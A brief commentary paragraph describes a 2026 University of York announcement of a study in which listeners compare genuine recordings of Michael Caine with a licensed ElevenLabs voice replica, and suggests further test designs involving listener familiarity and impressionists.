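The University of York's *Sir Michael Caine lends his voice to AI deepfake research* (2026) announces an experiment in which people compare genuine recordings of the actor, whose voice most British listeners will know, with a licensed ElevenLabs replica. Researchers from York and the University of Southampton will look for features of speech that reveal which is authentic. The August announcement gives no results. Comparing people who know Caine's voice well with people who do not would directly test the effect of familiarity, but converting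 a skilled impressionist's speech into Caine's voice would be a different and perhaps harder test.
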